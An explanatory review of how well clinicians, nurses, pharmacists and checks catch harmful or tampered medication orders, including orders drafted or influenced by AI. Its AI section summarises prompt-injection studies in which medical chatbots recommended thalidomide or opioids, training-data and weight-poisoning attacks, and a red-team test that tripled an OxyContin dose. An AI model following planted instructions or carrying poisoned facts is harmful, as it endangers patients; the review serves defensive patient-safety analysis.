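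Violato, Witschen and colleagues (2021), in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, put trainee respiratory therapists and paramedics beside an actor playing a doctor who repeatedly failed to insert a breathing tube. The students had practiced in class how to speak up about two weeks before the study began, but 21 of the 59 never directly challenged him. The researchers didn't count a mere question or suggestion as a challenge.

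The nurses in Hofling's study who never noticed the overdose are at least as worrying for on-screen orders as the nurses who deferred to the caller. The dose limit was on the label in front of them, and a nurse can overlook a number without any pressure from a doctor.

### Twenty nurses and six false monitors

In *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (2021), Willing, Dresen and colleagues falsified patient data, rather than an order as Hofling's team had, and left nurses to decide on treatment. They set up a six-bed ward in a German hospital's training center, where 20 intensive care nurses worked part of a night shift, one at a time. Actors played three of the patients, and the other three existed only on the central monitor in the hallway. The nurses knew it was a simulation but thought the study was about improving workflows.

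The first alarm came while the nurse was refilling a heparin pump. The monitor of an 89-year-old man recovering from a heart attack showed critically low blood pressure, although he was awake and said he felt fine. He was already receiving a drug to raise his blood pressure, and too much of it could have set off a cardiac crisis. If the nurse increased the dose, the actor playing him complained of headache and dizziness. A second monitor went off about a minute and a half after the first, then a third, until all six showed the same problem.

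No nurse rejected the readings during the first three stages, although a few made skeptical remarks. Twelve of the 20 rejected them once all six monitors were sounding. The other eight did not, even after a colleague said that something might be wrong with the monitors. Four of these eight stopped treating the patients because they no longer knew what to do, and four continued with treatment that would have harmed real patients.

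Even the 12 who succeeded had help from their colleague, a nurse who knew about the attack and had instructions to drop hints. All but one of the 20 participants received at least one hint. On a real ward, a colleague would probably be as confused as the participants were. But the simulation ended soon after the strongest hint, and a few more nurses might have worked it out with more time.

The first stage is a better guide to an attack on a single patient, because an attacker who wanted to harm one patient would have no reason to set off five more alarms. Willing and colleagues also made the last stage deliberately extreme, and none of the nurses had ever experienced anything like it. None of the 20 nurses stopped trusting the monitor in the first stage. That stage lasted less than a minute and a half on average, which was too short to show what they would eventually have done but long enough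 for a nurse to start treatment.

The nurses who rejected the readings behaved differently from the others in several ways.

| During the simulation | 12 nurses who rejected the readings | 8 nurses who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of exchanges with patients | 27.3 | 22 |
| Measured blood pressure by hand | 4 | 1 |
| Showed clear signs of stress in the last stage | 6 | 6 |
| Corrected treatment they had already given | 2 | 0 |
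| Still treating low blood pressure at the end | 0 | 4 |

The successful nurses mostly looked beyond the individual patient. In the last stage, they spent more time at the central monitor, where they could see all six readings together, and talked more with their colleague. They also talked to the patients more as the alarms multiplied, while the other nurses talked to them less and gave more treatment. One of the successful nurses told the colleague, "Look at my patients. They all feel fine."

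Some of these differences may have resulted from doubt rather than caused it. A nurse who has stopped trusting the monitor has to ask the patient instead, and no longer has a reason to raise the blood pressure. Calmness probably wasn't decisive, since half of the successful nurses were clearly stressed. Three of them were also aggressive and domineering toward their colleague.

Measuring by hand should have been enough to show that the monitors were wrong. A cuff and stethoscope lay beside the first patient, and any nurse who used them got a normal reading, but only five did. One of the five still didn't reject the monitors. This nurse saw that something was wrong with the devices and knew the cables were in the right place, but couldn't think of another explanation and gave up.

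Ten of the 12 successful nurses planned to call technical support, which Willing and colleagues considered the ideal response. Only one wondered aloud whether "somebody is messing with us". The rest suspected a technical fault, which was enough to protect the patients for the moment. But a hospital that mistakes tampering for a fault may replace one monitor and leave the attacker in control of the others.

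### The empty bag

Christian Dameff and Jeff Tully, two doctors with a background in hacking, have staged similar emergencies for other doctors. SC Media's *Doctors at RSA simulate emergency overdose caused by hacked medical pump* (2018) describes one at a security conference, where they tested a toxicologist, a specialist in poisoning, who knew nothing about the case beforehand. Her simulated patient was a 60-year-old man with chest pain and an abnormal heart rhythm, and she ordered a Cardizem drip to treat the rhythm.

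The pump then emptied the bag into him. He became lightheaded and lost consciousness, and his heart stopped. A mannequin took the actor's place, and the team began CPR. The doctor couldn't explain the cardiac arrest until Tully pointed out that the bag was already empty. She immediately recognized an overdose, ordered the treatment that saved the patient and asked for another pump. "I was not looking at the bag," she said afterward. Even after seeing that it was empty, she had suspected only a malfunction.

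One doctor on a stage can't provide a detection rate, and she was distracted by a cardiac arrest. But she was an expert in overdoses and still needed somebody to show her the evidence. In the example of heparin at ten times the dose, another clue for the nurse is that the bag runs out much too soon. A nurse who has just hung the bag is more likely to notice this than a doctor leading a resuscitation, but only if the nurse comes back before it is empty.

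Dameff, Tully and colleagues published a paper on their simulations in 2019. *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick* (Thompson, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) interprets that paper and the German study as showing that some clinicians can manage the physical effects of a compromised device, but they often fail to recognize the attack that caused them.

Dameff, Tully and a computer science student, Maxwell Bland, also showed that an attacker could change laboratory results on their way to the patient's record. UC San Diego's *How unsecured, obsolete medical record systems and medical devices put patient lives* (2018) explains that they did this on a test network rather than in a hospital. They made normal blood results look like either a severe complication of diabetes, which a doctor would treat with an insulin drip, or extremely low potassium, which calls for a potassium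 drip. Either treatment could kill a patient who didn't need it.

No clinicians took part in the demonstration, so it did not measure how many would have been fooled. But false potassium results would probably be harder to detect than false blood pressures. A patient whose blood pressure is falsely reported as low can say that he feels well, and a nurse can check it with a cuff. Nobody at the bedside can see that a potassium level is normal. One doctor told Thompson and colleagues there would be "no way of independently verifying" it. A second blood test would help only if the result reached the ward without passing through the same compromised connection.

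### What clinicians expect of themselves

Thompson and colleagues interviewed 12 US hospital clinicians in 2024 and surveyed 303 clinicians in the US, the UK and Canada in early 2025. Just over half of the survey respondents were nurses. Respondents rated three kinds of security failure in equipment they used every day: someone sees private data, someone alters the data, or the system stops working. Overall, they considered altered data the most harmful and the least likely.

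But clinicians considered altered data in electronic records, the system that holds the orders, about as likely as a leak. The low overall rating came from other equipment, above all patient monitors. For monitors, the odds of a higher likelihood rating were about 3% as high for false readings as for a leak. This suggests that clinicians can imagine tampering with records more easily than with bedside devices, although the records scenario involved altered laboratory values rather than altered orders.

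The interviewees' main defense was their own judgment. Nine of the 12 were confident that it would expose glaring errors but worried about subtle ones, and none described any training or security measure meant to deal with false data. One doctor called this judgment "gestalt", an overall impression of the patient that counts for more than any single result. She explained that if a patient looks sick, she would still admit them after a normal scan.

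Her example concerns ignoring good news, which is the cautious choice. The nurses in the German simulation had to ignore an alarm, and if it had been real, doing nothing could have cost the patient's life. Yet nurses will seldom have better evidence that readings are false. The patients looked well, the two who could speak said they felt fine, and eventually the readings showed the same unlikely problem in all six at once. Even then, 8 of the 20 nurses failed to reject the readings.

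Clinicians may also sense that a patient is in danger without realizing that the data are false. Another interviewee imagined someone editing an X-ray to hide a collapsed lung. The clinician would look for other causes of the symptoms, and the patient could meanwhile die in the scanner.

Hofling's older study also gives reason to doubt this confidence. His team described the telephone order to 33 student and graduate nurses at another hospital, and 31 (94%) said they would refuse it. Only 5% of the nurses who actually received the call refused. This gap doesn't measure how much clinicians overestimate themselves, because the two groups were different people, most of those predicting were still students, and they had no doctor hurrying them. But it is a good reason to test clinicians rather than ask them what they would do.

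Thompson and colleagues told participants that the data were false and asked what would happen, so they didn't test whether anyone could spot false data. A nurse on a ward has to think of that possibility unprompted. Some of the interviewees' confidence also depended on other checks. Five expected routine checks such as barcode scanning to catch a medication cabinet that had dispensed the wrong drug. Scanning can catch that error, but it can't reveal a manipulated order.

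Four interviewees considered attacks on clinical data impossible in at least some cases, and two said an attacker would need medical expertise. That may rule out many outside criminals, but many people who work in hospitals have that expertise.

### The altered orders in Pittsburgh

On December 5, 2022, a former graduate nurse at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh used a resident physician's login to tamper with two patients' prescriptions. He had finished nursing school but was not yet fully licensed, and he had no authority to prescribe. The grand jury charged that he changed a diabetic patient's heparin and insulin orders and canceled a surgical patient's order for a narcotic painkiller, the Pittsburgh Union Progress reported. The indictment gave no motive.

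A Pittsburgh resident pleaded guilty to one count of computer fraud in January 2024, according to *Pittsburgh Resident Pleads Guilty to Computer Fraud Charge* (2024), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Western District of Pennsylvania. In May, a judge sentenced him to 24 months in prison, the most the sentencing guidelines recommended. In *Pittsburgh Resident Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison for Computer Fraud* (2024), prosecutors say his attempt to modify two patients' prescriptions put one of them at risk of serious bodily harm. Neither patient received the drugs.

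Neither the prosecutors' announcements nor the newspaper report identifies who or what stopped the drugs. A nurse might have caught the bad orders at the bedside and refused to give the doses. A pharmacist might also have rejected the changes, a hard stop might have blocked them, or the resident might have noticed unfamiliar orders in their own name. The doses also may not have been due yet. The case therefore provides no evidence about whether the final human check works.

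Tampering can also take treatment away, as with the canceled painkiller. A surgical patient may be harmed by the missed dose itself. A nurse can't compare a missing order with anything on the screen, and would have to remember the earlier order or respond to the patient's pain.

The case also conflicts with Thompson and colleagues' statement that there has been no evidence of a real-world "integrity attack". They define integrity failures as the malicious alteration of clinical data or device function. Changing a patient's heparin and insulin orders with a stolen or borrowed login fits that definition, even if the change never affected treatment. They may have had in mind outside hackers or attacks that reached a patient, but their statement is still too broad. Hospitals should already be planning for insiders who use a colleague's login.

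Other cases may have gone unrecognized, because staff could easily blame the harm on illness or an ordinary mistake if nobody checked who had changed the record.

### Forged prescriptions for narcotics

Other forgers want pharmacists to fill their orders so that they can get the drugs. In January 2024, prosecutors in Nassau County, New York, charged a 21-year-old Florida man with taking over several doctors' electronic prescribing accounts. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Prosecutors* (2024), they alleged that he helped lead a group that issued tens of thousands of prescriptions for narcotics and other controlled drugs, typically in invented names, and sent runners to collect the drugs from pharmacies in several states. His lawyer said he looked forward to having his client exonerated.

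If the allegations are true, pharmacists filled a large number of forged prescriptions. These came from real doctors' accounts, so a pharmacist would probably have had to call the doctor to expose them. At Allegheny General, a call to the resident could also have exposed the altered orders.

Hospital staff have more information than those pharmacists did, because an invented patient has no real illness to compare with the order and will never complain about the drug. The alleged forgers also wanted drugs to sell, so they didn't need to order anything medically unusual. Someone trying to injure a hospital patient must order something harmful, which staff at least have a chance to notice. Prosecutors didn't say how many forged prescriptions pharmacists turned away, so we can't calculate a detection rate from this case.

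The investigation led to the Florida man after another man was arrested outside a pharmacy in Great Neck, on Long Island, in February 2023. That man had just collected two prescriptions that weren't in his name. Prosecutors did not say whether a pharmacist had raised the alarm.

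## Do clinicians catch harmful instructions that come from AI?

Doctors catch most harmful AI advice when the error is extreme and they have already decided what they would do. In a simulated intensive care unit, they stopped 83% of the unsafe doses that an AI system appeared to recommend. Bad advice misled doctors much more in other experiments, where the mistakes were subtler or the AI's answer came first. A nurse, by contrast, receives an AI-drafted order after it has been signed, usually with nothing on the screen to show that an AI wrote it.

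### Where AI now touches orders

AI can influence an order before the nurse sees it. Some note-taking tools that listen to a consultation also prepare the orders the doctor mentioned, ready to sign. Other systems read the patient's record and suggest what to do next. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* points out that hospital language models take in outside data in real time, which exposes them to prompt injection.

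Researchers are also developing systems that recommend doses. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes three kinds for patients with sepsis. Some forecast how much fluid a patient will need, some estimate whether more fluid would help, and some learn from past cases what to give at each step.

In all these uses, a doctor still decides. Utah is testing prescription renewals with less involvement from doctors. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic, under a program that lets the state waive certain rules for companies testing new technology. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a patient chooses from about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. The list includes drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and asthma.

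The Utah Department of Commerce has set similar terms for a second company, Legion. A third, Nolla Health, goes further by letting its AI write first prescriptions (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). All three pilots start with a doctor checking every prescription and later relax the checks.

| Company | What the AI prescribes | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor reviews afterward |
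|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 |
| Legion | Renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000, then a random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and refills of acne treatments applied to the skin | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients, daily, then a weekly sample |

Doctronic has moved slowly toward automatic renewals. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to end this practice soon. From January through September, patients made 2,317 requests and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to Nonalgorithmic. With so few requests spread over so many medicines, doctors have probably not finished the first 250 reviews for much of the list.

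Early results for ordinary renewals look good. Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. In slides about the pilot, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the system tended to be too cautious. But if the reviewers saw the AI's decision before making their own, automation bias may have made them more likely to agree with it.

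A period of close review can also end before anything dangerous turns up. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 were unsafe, a company's first 1,250 requests would have a 29% chance of producing none. An attacker could wait until reviews became less frequent. A doctor who reviews a prescription afterward may prevent the next mistake, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

In March, eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot because they were worried about side effects and drug interactions, which are accidental harms.

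### Can somebody steer the advice?

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, ran 216 simulated conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial AI models. The models recommended the unsafe or unsuitable treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations with planted hidden instructions (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 without them. The recommendations included ginseng for a patient with bleeding, the opioid oxycodone for a tension headache, and thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant woman.

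When the simulated patient then asked about safety, the model's follow-up advice still included the harmful recommendation in 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations. A doctor who doubts a draft would therefore gain little from asking the same AI whether the draft is safe.

Larger models did no better in a short second test. Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide case on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the models gave the dangerous recommendation in 14 of 15 attempts. An older, smaller Claude model had refused to recommend thalidomide in the first test, though the attack was different. AI companies have released newer models since then, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often the latest ones would fail. The percentages may be more relevant to hospitals with little money, where small models like those in the first test are common.

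No clinician took part, so the study measures only whether the harmful advice appeared. Most doctors would recognize that thalidomide is dangerous in pregnancy, but oxycodone for dental pain looks more like ordinary poor prescribing. Even without planted instructions, 10 of the models' 36 follow-up answers in the opioid cases repeated mildly inappropriate advice. A doctor who noticed such advice would probably correct it without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the tool.

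An attacker could also corrupt a model before a hospital starts using it. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful answers but scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes a similar attack on models that have already been trained. Researchers planted false medical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, without making it worse at other medical tasks.

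A hospital that tests a model before buying it could therefore miss the problem. Alber and colleagues had more success with separate software that compared the model's answers with a database of established medical knowledge and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This automated plausibility check works because it doesn't rely on the corrupted model.

### A tripled dose in the doctor's briefing

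In January 2026, the security company Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot, which is separate from the Utah renewal pilot. Its *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how researchers posed as a patient with chronic back pain and misled the chatbot about the standard dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone. The chatbot then wrote a note recommending 30 milligrams every 12 hours. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that this is triple the typical dose for most adults.

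Doctronic sends notes like this to a doctor before a video visit. The supposed patient had asked only for the standard dose, so the doctor would have seen the overdose as the AI's recommendation, not a patient's push for more opioids. The service keeps its notes as medical history, so the false dose also appeared in the same user's later chats. Anyone who checked the new recommendation against that history would have found that they matched.

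Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told MedCity News (2026) that unsafe text from a chatbot "doesn't authorize a prescription". The Utah pilot excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin, and the AI can't start a new drug or change the treatment plan. If the software enforces those limits separately from the chatbot, they will hold even when somebody fools the chatbot and no doctor notices.

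The state took a similar view after about three months, when a practitioner still had to authorize every renewal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges the security findings but concludes that the safeguards greatly reduce the chance of harm to "typical users". Officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents. That is reassuring about patients who use the service honestly, but it doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

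Pavelle said that a licensed doctor reviews every prescription outside Utah. Mindgard never completed a visit or asked for a prescription, so its test doesn't show whether a doctor would have caught the tripled dose. Mindgard suspects that an overworked doctor might miss it, since doctors were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking and would have had little time to read the note.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

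Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors would notice harmful instructions from AI in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*. Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each saw six simulated patients with sepsis. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher playing the bedside nurse.

For each patient, the doctor first looked at whatever information they wanted and chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. A screen then showed the AI's recommendation, and the doctor could revise their own doses. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

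The AI was fictional, and the researchers wrote its recommendations themselves. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, and the first was always safe so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| What the doctor did | Unsafe recommendation | Safe recommendation |
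|---|---|---|
| Stopped it | 83% | 29% |
| Stopped it or asked for a senior or second opinion | 92% | Not reported |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |

The 92% rejection rate for unsafe advice in the paper's summary includes doctors who asked for another opinion without stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but in a real unit the drug might already be running by the time one arrived. If only doctors who stopped the dose themselves count as rejecting the advice, 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead.

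Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Many of these rejections weren't really mistakes, because the doctors had chosen widely different doses for the same patients and some would have preferred their own. But with so many safe recommendations rejected, a rejection is weak evidence that a recommendation is unsafe. If 1 recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe, only about 1 rejection in 350 will be of an unsafe one, or 1 in 316 using the 92% figure. A hospital that reviewed rejected AI recommendations to detect an attack would mostly find disagreements about doses.

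The advice still had some influence, and doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of cases after seeing it. Unsafe recommendations shifted their noradrenaline doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 for safe ones, probably because the unsafe doses were much further from what doctors usually order. The doctors who changed their doses most tended to be those who asked for another opinion. If no colleague is available, an absurd recommendation could still shift a doctor's prescription partway toward it.

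Half of the doctors wore working eye-tracking glasses. These doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the recommendation was unsafe, but they didn't look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient. They had just studied all three, so they may not have needed to. They seem to have compared the AI's dose with the one they already had in mind, without investigating why the two differed.

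That is a quick, sensible way to reject an extreme dose, but it would fail if falsified readings had misled both the doctor and the AI.

### The nurse who argued with the doctor

In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse had three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. This worked on 2 of the 38 doctors (5%), both junior, who had planned to stop an unsafe dose but then let it through.

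No doctor changed in the other direction, from accepting an unsafe recommendation to stopping it, even though the nurse was scripted to challenge doctors whether or not they had followed the AI. Only a few doctors can have accepted an unsafe recommendation in the first place, so this is weak evidence. It is still the closest the experiment comes to a nurse on a ward doubting a dose the doctor has already approved.

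Conditions were also easier than on a real ward. The doctors weren't under time pressure, and a third of the recommendations were dangerous. Festor and colleagues accept that their extreme definition of "unsafe" may have led them to overestimate how well doctors stop bad advice.

### Do explanations help?

Developers often hope that doctors will spot bad advice more easily if the AI explains it. The screen in the simulation showed four explanations at once:

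- how much better the AI rated its dose than the alternatives
- how the dose would change the patient's predicted risk of dying soon
- the five pieces of patient data that had counted most
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analyzed where 19 of the doctors in this experiment looked. On average, the doctors' eyes settled on an explanation 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance. Unsafe advice did attract more attention overall, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. With so few doctors, the study can't rule out that explanations help a little.

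The doctors nevertheless gave the explanations an average rating of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness. Their rating of each explanation was unrelated to how much they had looked at it. A hospital that asks its staff whether an AI's explanations are useful may therefore learn little about whether anyone uses them.

Explanations may work better when the reader can check them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) makes this case for chest X-rays, where the reader can check the image for the evidence. With a drug order, a nurse or doctor can look up a claim like "the potassium was low this morning", but not one like "this dose lowers the predicted risk of death".

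### When doctors follow bad advice

Other experiments are less reassuring. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure from written cases. Their accuracy was 73.0% without AI. It rose by 2.9 percentage points with a standard AI model and fell by 11.3 points with a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in very old patients. When the biased model's predictions came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over the biased model without explanations could have been due to chance.

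Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to stop its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. The doctors worked through six cases and could consult a chatbot's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free recommendations.

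The closest comparison to an AI-drafted order is an AI-drafted reply to a patient. For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox in which an AI had already drafted the replies. Some drafts contained planted errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of those unedited. Like a doctor with an order ready to sign, they had a finished text that they could send with one click.

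| Experiment | What was wrong | Did the doctor decide first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Festor | Extreme doses | Yes | Doctors stopped 83% |
| Jabbour | Diagnoses from a biased model | No | Accuracy fell by 11.3 points |
| Qazi | Errors in half of the chatbot's advice | No | Accuracy was 73.3%, against 84.9% with sound advice |
| Biro | Errors in message drafts | No | Doctors sent 35–45% unedited |

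These results measure different things. An 11-point fall in accuracy doesn't mean that doctors followed only 11% of the bad advice, because some would have got the case wrong anyway. But the difference between the first row and the last is too large to be explained by how the researchers counted.

Much of the difference probably comes from how obvious the errors were. An intensive care doctor who regularly orders noradrenaline can recognize an extreme dose at once, but a wrong diagnosis can fit most of a patient's symptoms, and an otherwise correct message can contain a single wrong line.

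Doctors are probably also more likely to catch an AI's error if they decide on their own answer first. In the sepsis simulation, doctors wrote down their own doses before they saw the AI's, so any large difference was obvious. Doctors who start from a draft have to notice errors without an answer of their own to compare the draft with. But the sepsis simulation also had the most extreme errors, so it is unclear whether the size of the errors or deciding first helped more.

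Labeling advice as AI-generated explains less than one might expect, because the doctors in these experiments generally knew that it came from an AI. What they heard about the AI may have mattered more. Festor's team told doctors that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients, then asked them outright whether they would stop its recommendation. That setup invites doubt, unlike a ready-made draft with a "send" button.

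An attacker using an AI tool to get a harmful order past a doctor therefore seems more likely to succeed with a moderate error in a ready-made draft than with an extreme one in a system that asks for the doctor's opinion first. Hospitals are adopting drafting tools to save doctors the work of starting from scratch, but that work seems to have protected the patients in the simulation.

### What reaches the nurse

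The doctors in all these studies were responsible for accepting or refusing advice. By the time a nurse opens the administration record, the doctor has decided and the advice has become an order. The nurse hasn't worked out a dose beforehand, may not know that an AI was involved, and has to persuade the prescriber to change the order.

The missing label may make nurses less inclined to defer to AI-drafted orders, since Festor and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI advice swayed people more than human advice did. But the nurse sees a doctor's name instead, and in the telephone experiments of the 1960s a doctor's name was enough to get nearly every nurse to comply. Without the label, nurses also can't single out AI-drafted orders for a closer look.

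AI systems that recommend doses could remove a check that nurses now perform without thinking of it as a check. Festor and colleagues explain that intensive care doctors don't usually order an exact hourly dose of fluid or noradrenaline. They set a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the drug within a reasonable range to reach it. A nurse working this way notices when the patient needs far less than expected. If an AI system supplies the exact dose and the doctor signs it, the nurse gives that dose instead of adjusting the drug to a target, and might not notice that the patient needs less.

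There is some direct evidence that misleading AI affects nurses as it does doctors. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten real past cases using AI tools meant to warn of emergencies. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was misleading, whichever combination of predictions and explanations they saw. Nearly all were students, and they were judging how sick a patient was, not whether to give a drug.

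The older simulations without AI are a better guide to the bedside check than the 83% figure. Like nurses at the bedside, the nurses Douglass and colleagues tested had an order to carry out and no dose of their own to compare it with, and most missed the wrong dose even with a double check. Having an AI draft the order would not make that error easier to see.

The Utah pilots involve no nurse, so once doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance, the pharmacist becomes the last professional to see them. In the Chicago newspaper test, about half of the pharmacies sold dangerous drug pairs without comment. With a renewal, the pharmacist can compare the new prescription with an earlier one, so a changed dose should stand out, but a first prescription offers no such comparison. Nolla Health's system can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and its pilot includes no oral drugs,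 so if somebody manipulated the AI and the pharmacist missed it, the patient would get the wrong acne cream.

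## How much protection do several checks in a row give?

Two checks usually stop more wrong orders than one, but often fewer than they would if each check missed errors independently. In the 2026 simulation trial, two nurses caught only about a third of the errors that a nurse working alone would have missed. People who check the same order tend to miss the same errors, and someone who tampers with an order can choose an error that both checkers are likely to miss.

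### Multiplying the miss rates

Westbrook traces double-checking to the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the principle of redundancy from engineering, which means having a backup in case one part fails. If the first person misses a share *m*₁ of errors, the second misses *m*₂, and they fail independently, both will miss a share *m*₁ × *m*₂. If a third person misses *m*₃, also independently, all three will miss *m*₁ × *m*₂ × *m*₃.

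In an example from Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026), a nurse misses 1 error in 20. Two such nurses would both miss 1 in 400, and three would all miss 1 in 8,000. If each person finds only 70% of errors, two should find 91% and three 97.3%, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*.

Two checks fail independently only if the second person is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first person missed it. An independent double check doesn't guarantee this, because two nurses can work separately and still both find the same error hard to spot.

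A check that can't detect an error has a miss rate of 1, so adding it doesn't lower the combined miss rate. Lean Blog retells a story from an anonymous online forum, which the blog's author couldn't verify. In the story, a nurse drew up insulin and a diuretic from vials of the same size and put each drug in the syringe meant for the other. A colleague then checked the patient, the insulin label, the order, the blood sugar and the dose, all of which were correct. Nobody had asked her to check what was in the syringes, so additional colleagues following the same procedure would have missed the swap too.

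A hospital may count six or seven checks between the doctor entering an order and the patient receiving the treatment. The dispensing cabinet and the barcode scan usually have a miss rate close to 1 for a manipulated order, because both compare the treatment with the order. An estimate of the combined protection should therefore multiply the miss rates of only those checks that test plausibility, such as dose warnings, the pharmacist's review, the pump's limits and the nurse's judgment.

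### Two nurses against the formula

In the 2026 trial, nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the planted errors and missed 33.7%. If two checks were independent, together they would miss 0.337 × 0.337, or 11.4%. The pairs found 77.7% and missed 22.3%, so the second check reduced missed errors by about a third, rather than the two-thirds expected from independent checks.

The table applies the same calculation to subgroups of the trial and to two of the smaller simulations.

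| Simulation | Found by single check | Predicted for two independent checks | Found by double check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 trial, all nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| 2026 trial, experienced nurses | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| 2026 trial, early-career nurses | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| Alsulami, faults in the order or record | 64% | 87% | 88% |
| Douglass, wrong vial | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| Douglass, wrong dose for the patient's weight | 9% | 17% | 33% |

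The formula is more accurate than the trial's overall result suggests. Experienced nurses came close enough to its prediction that chance could explain the difference, and Alsulami's nurses matched it. Douglass's pairs did better than it predicted. That may be chance, since the whole study had only 43 pairs, but the pairs could also talk to each other, and two people with vague doubts may stop a dose that either would have given alone.

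The large shortfall was among early-career nurses, and social loafing explains part of it. These nurses found 26% more errors alone than as the first checker in a pair, so the first checker found roughly 58% of errors. If the second nurse had worked independently and as well as a nurse alone, the pair should have found about 89%, or 82% if the second nurse had also found only 58%. Pairs found 67%, so most of the gap must have another cause, probably that the second nurse missed many of the same errors as the first. These estimates are rough because they treat the two nurses in a pair as equally skilled.

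Two nurses can miss the same errors even when both check as carefully as they would alone. Suppose half the planted errors are obvious and a nurse misses 1% of them, while the other half are hard and a nurse misses 66%. One nurse then misses 33.5% overall, about the same as in the trial. Two nurses working separately both miss 0.01% of the obvious errors and 43.6% of the hard ones, or 21.8% overall. Together they find 78.2%, almost exactly what the trial's pairs found.

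In general, the share of errors that two equally good nurses both miss equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in the miss rate from one error to another. The formula for independent checks leaves out the variance. The more errors differ in how hard they are to see, the less a second nurse adds.

### Why checks fail together

The people who check an order one after another mostly read the same record. If someone has falsified that record, the checkers' agreement is no evidence that the order is right.

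CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes an accidental overdose of the heart drug digoxin. A patient arrived at a rehabilitation facility with a recorded dose that was ten times too high. The admitting doctor correctly converted it from milligrams to micrograms, but the result was still 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the daily maximum and didn't call the doctor. A nurse copied the dose onto the administration record, and the patient received it.

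A false label can mislead everyone who reads it in the same way. Lean Blog describes a Nashville hospital where a pharmacy technician filled syringes with potassium phosphate and labeled them as a local anesthetic. Four patients received the wrong drug. The syringes held clear liquid, and anyone who read the labels would have found nothing wrong.

People also check less carefully when they trust whoever checked before them. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document that somebody else had already reviewed. The second reader spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first had been highly reliable, but not when the first had been less reliable.

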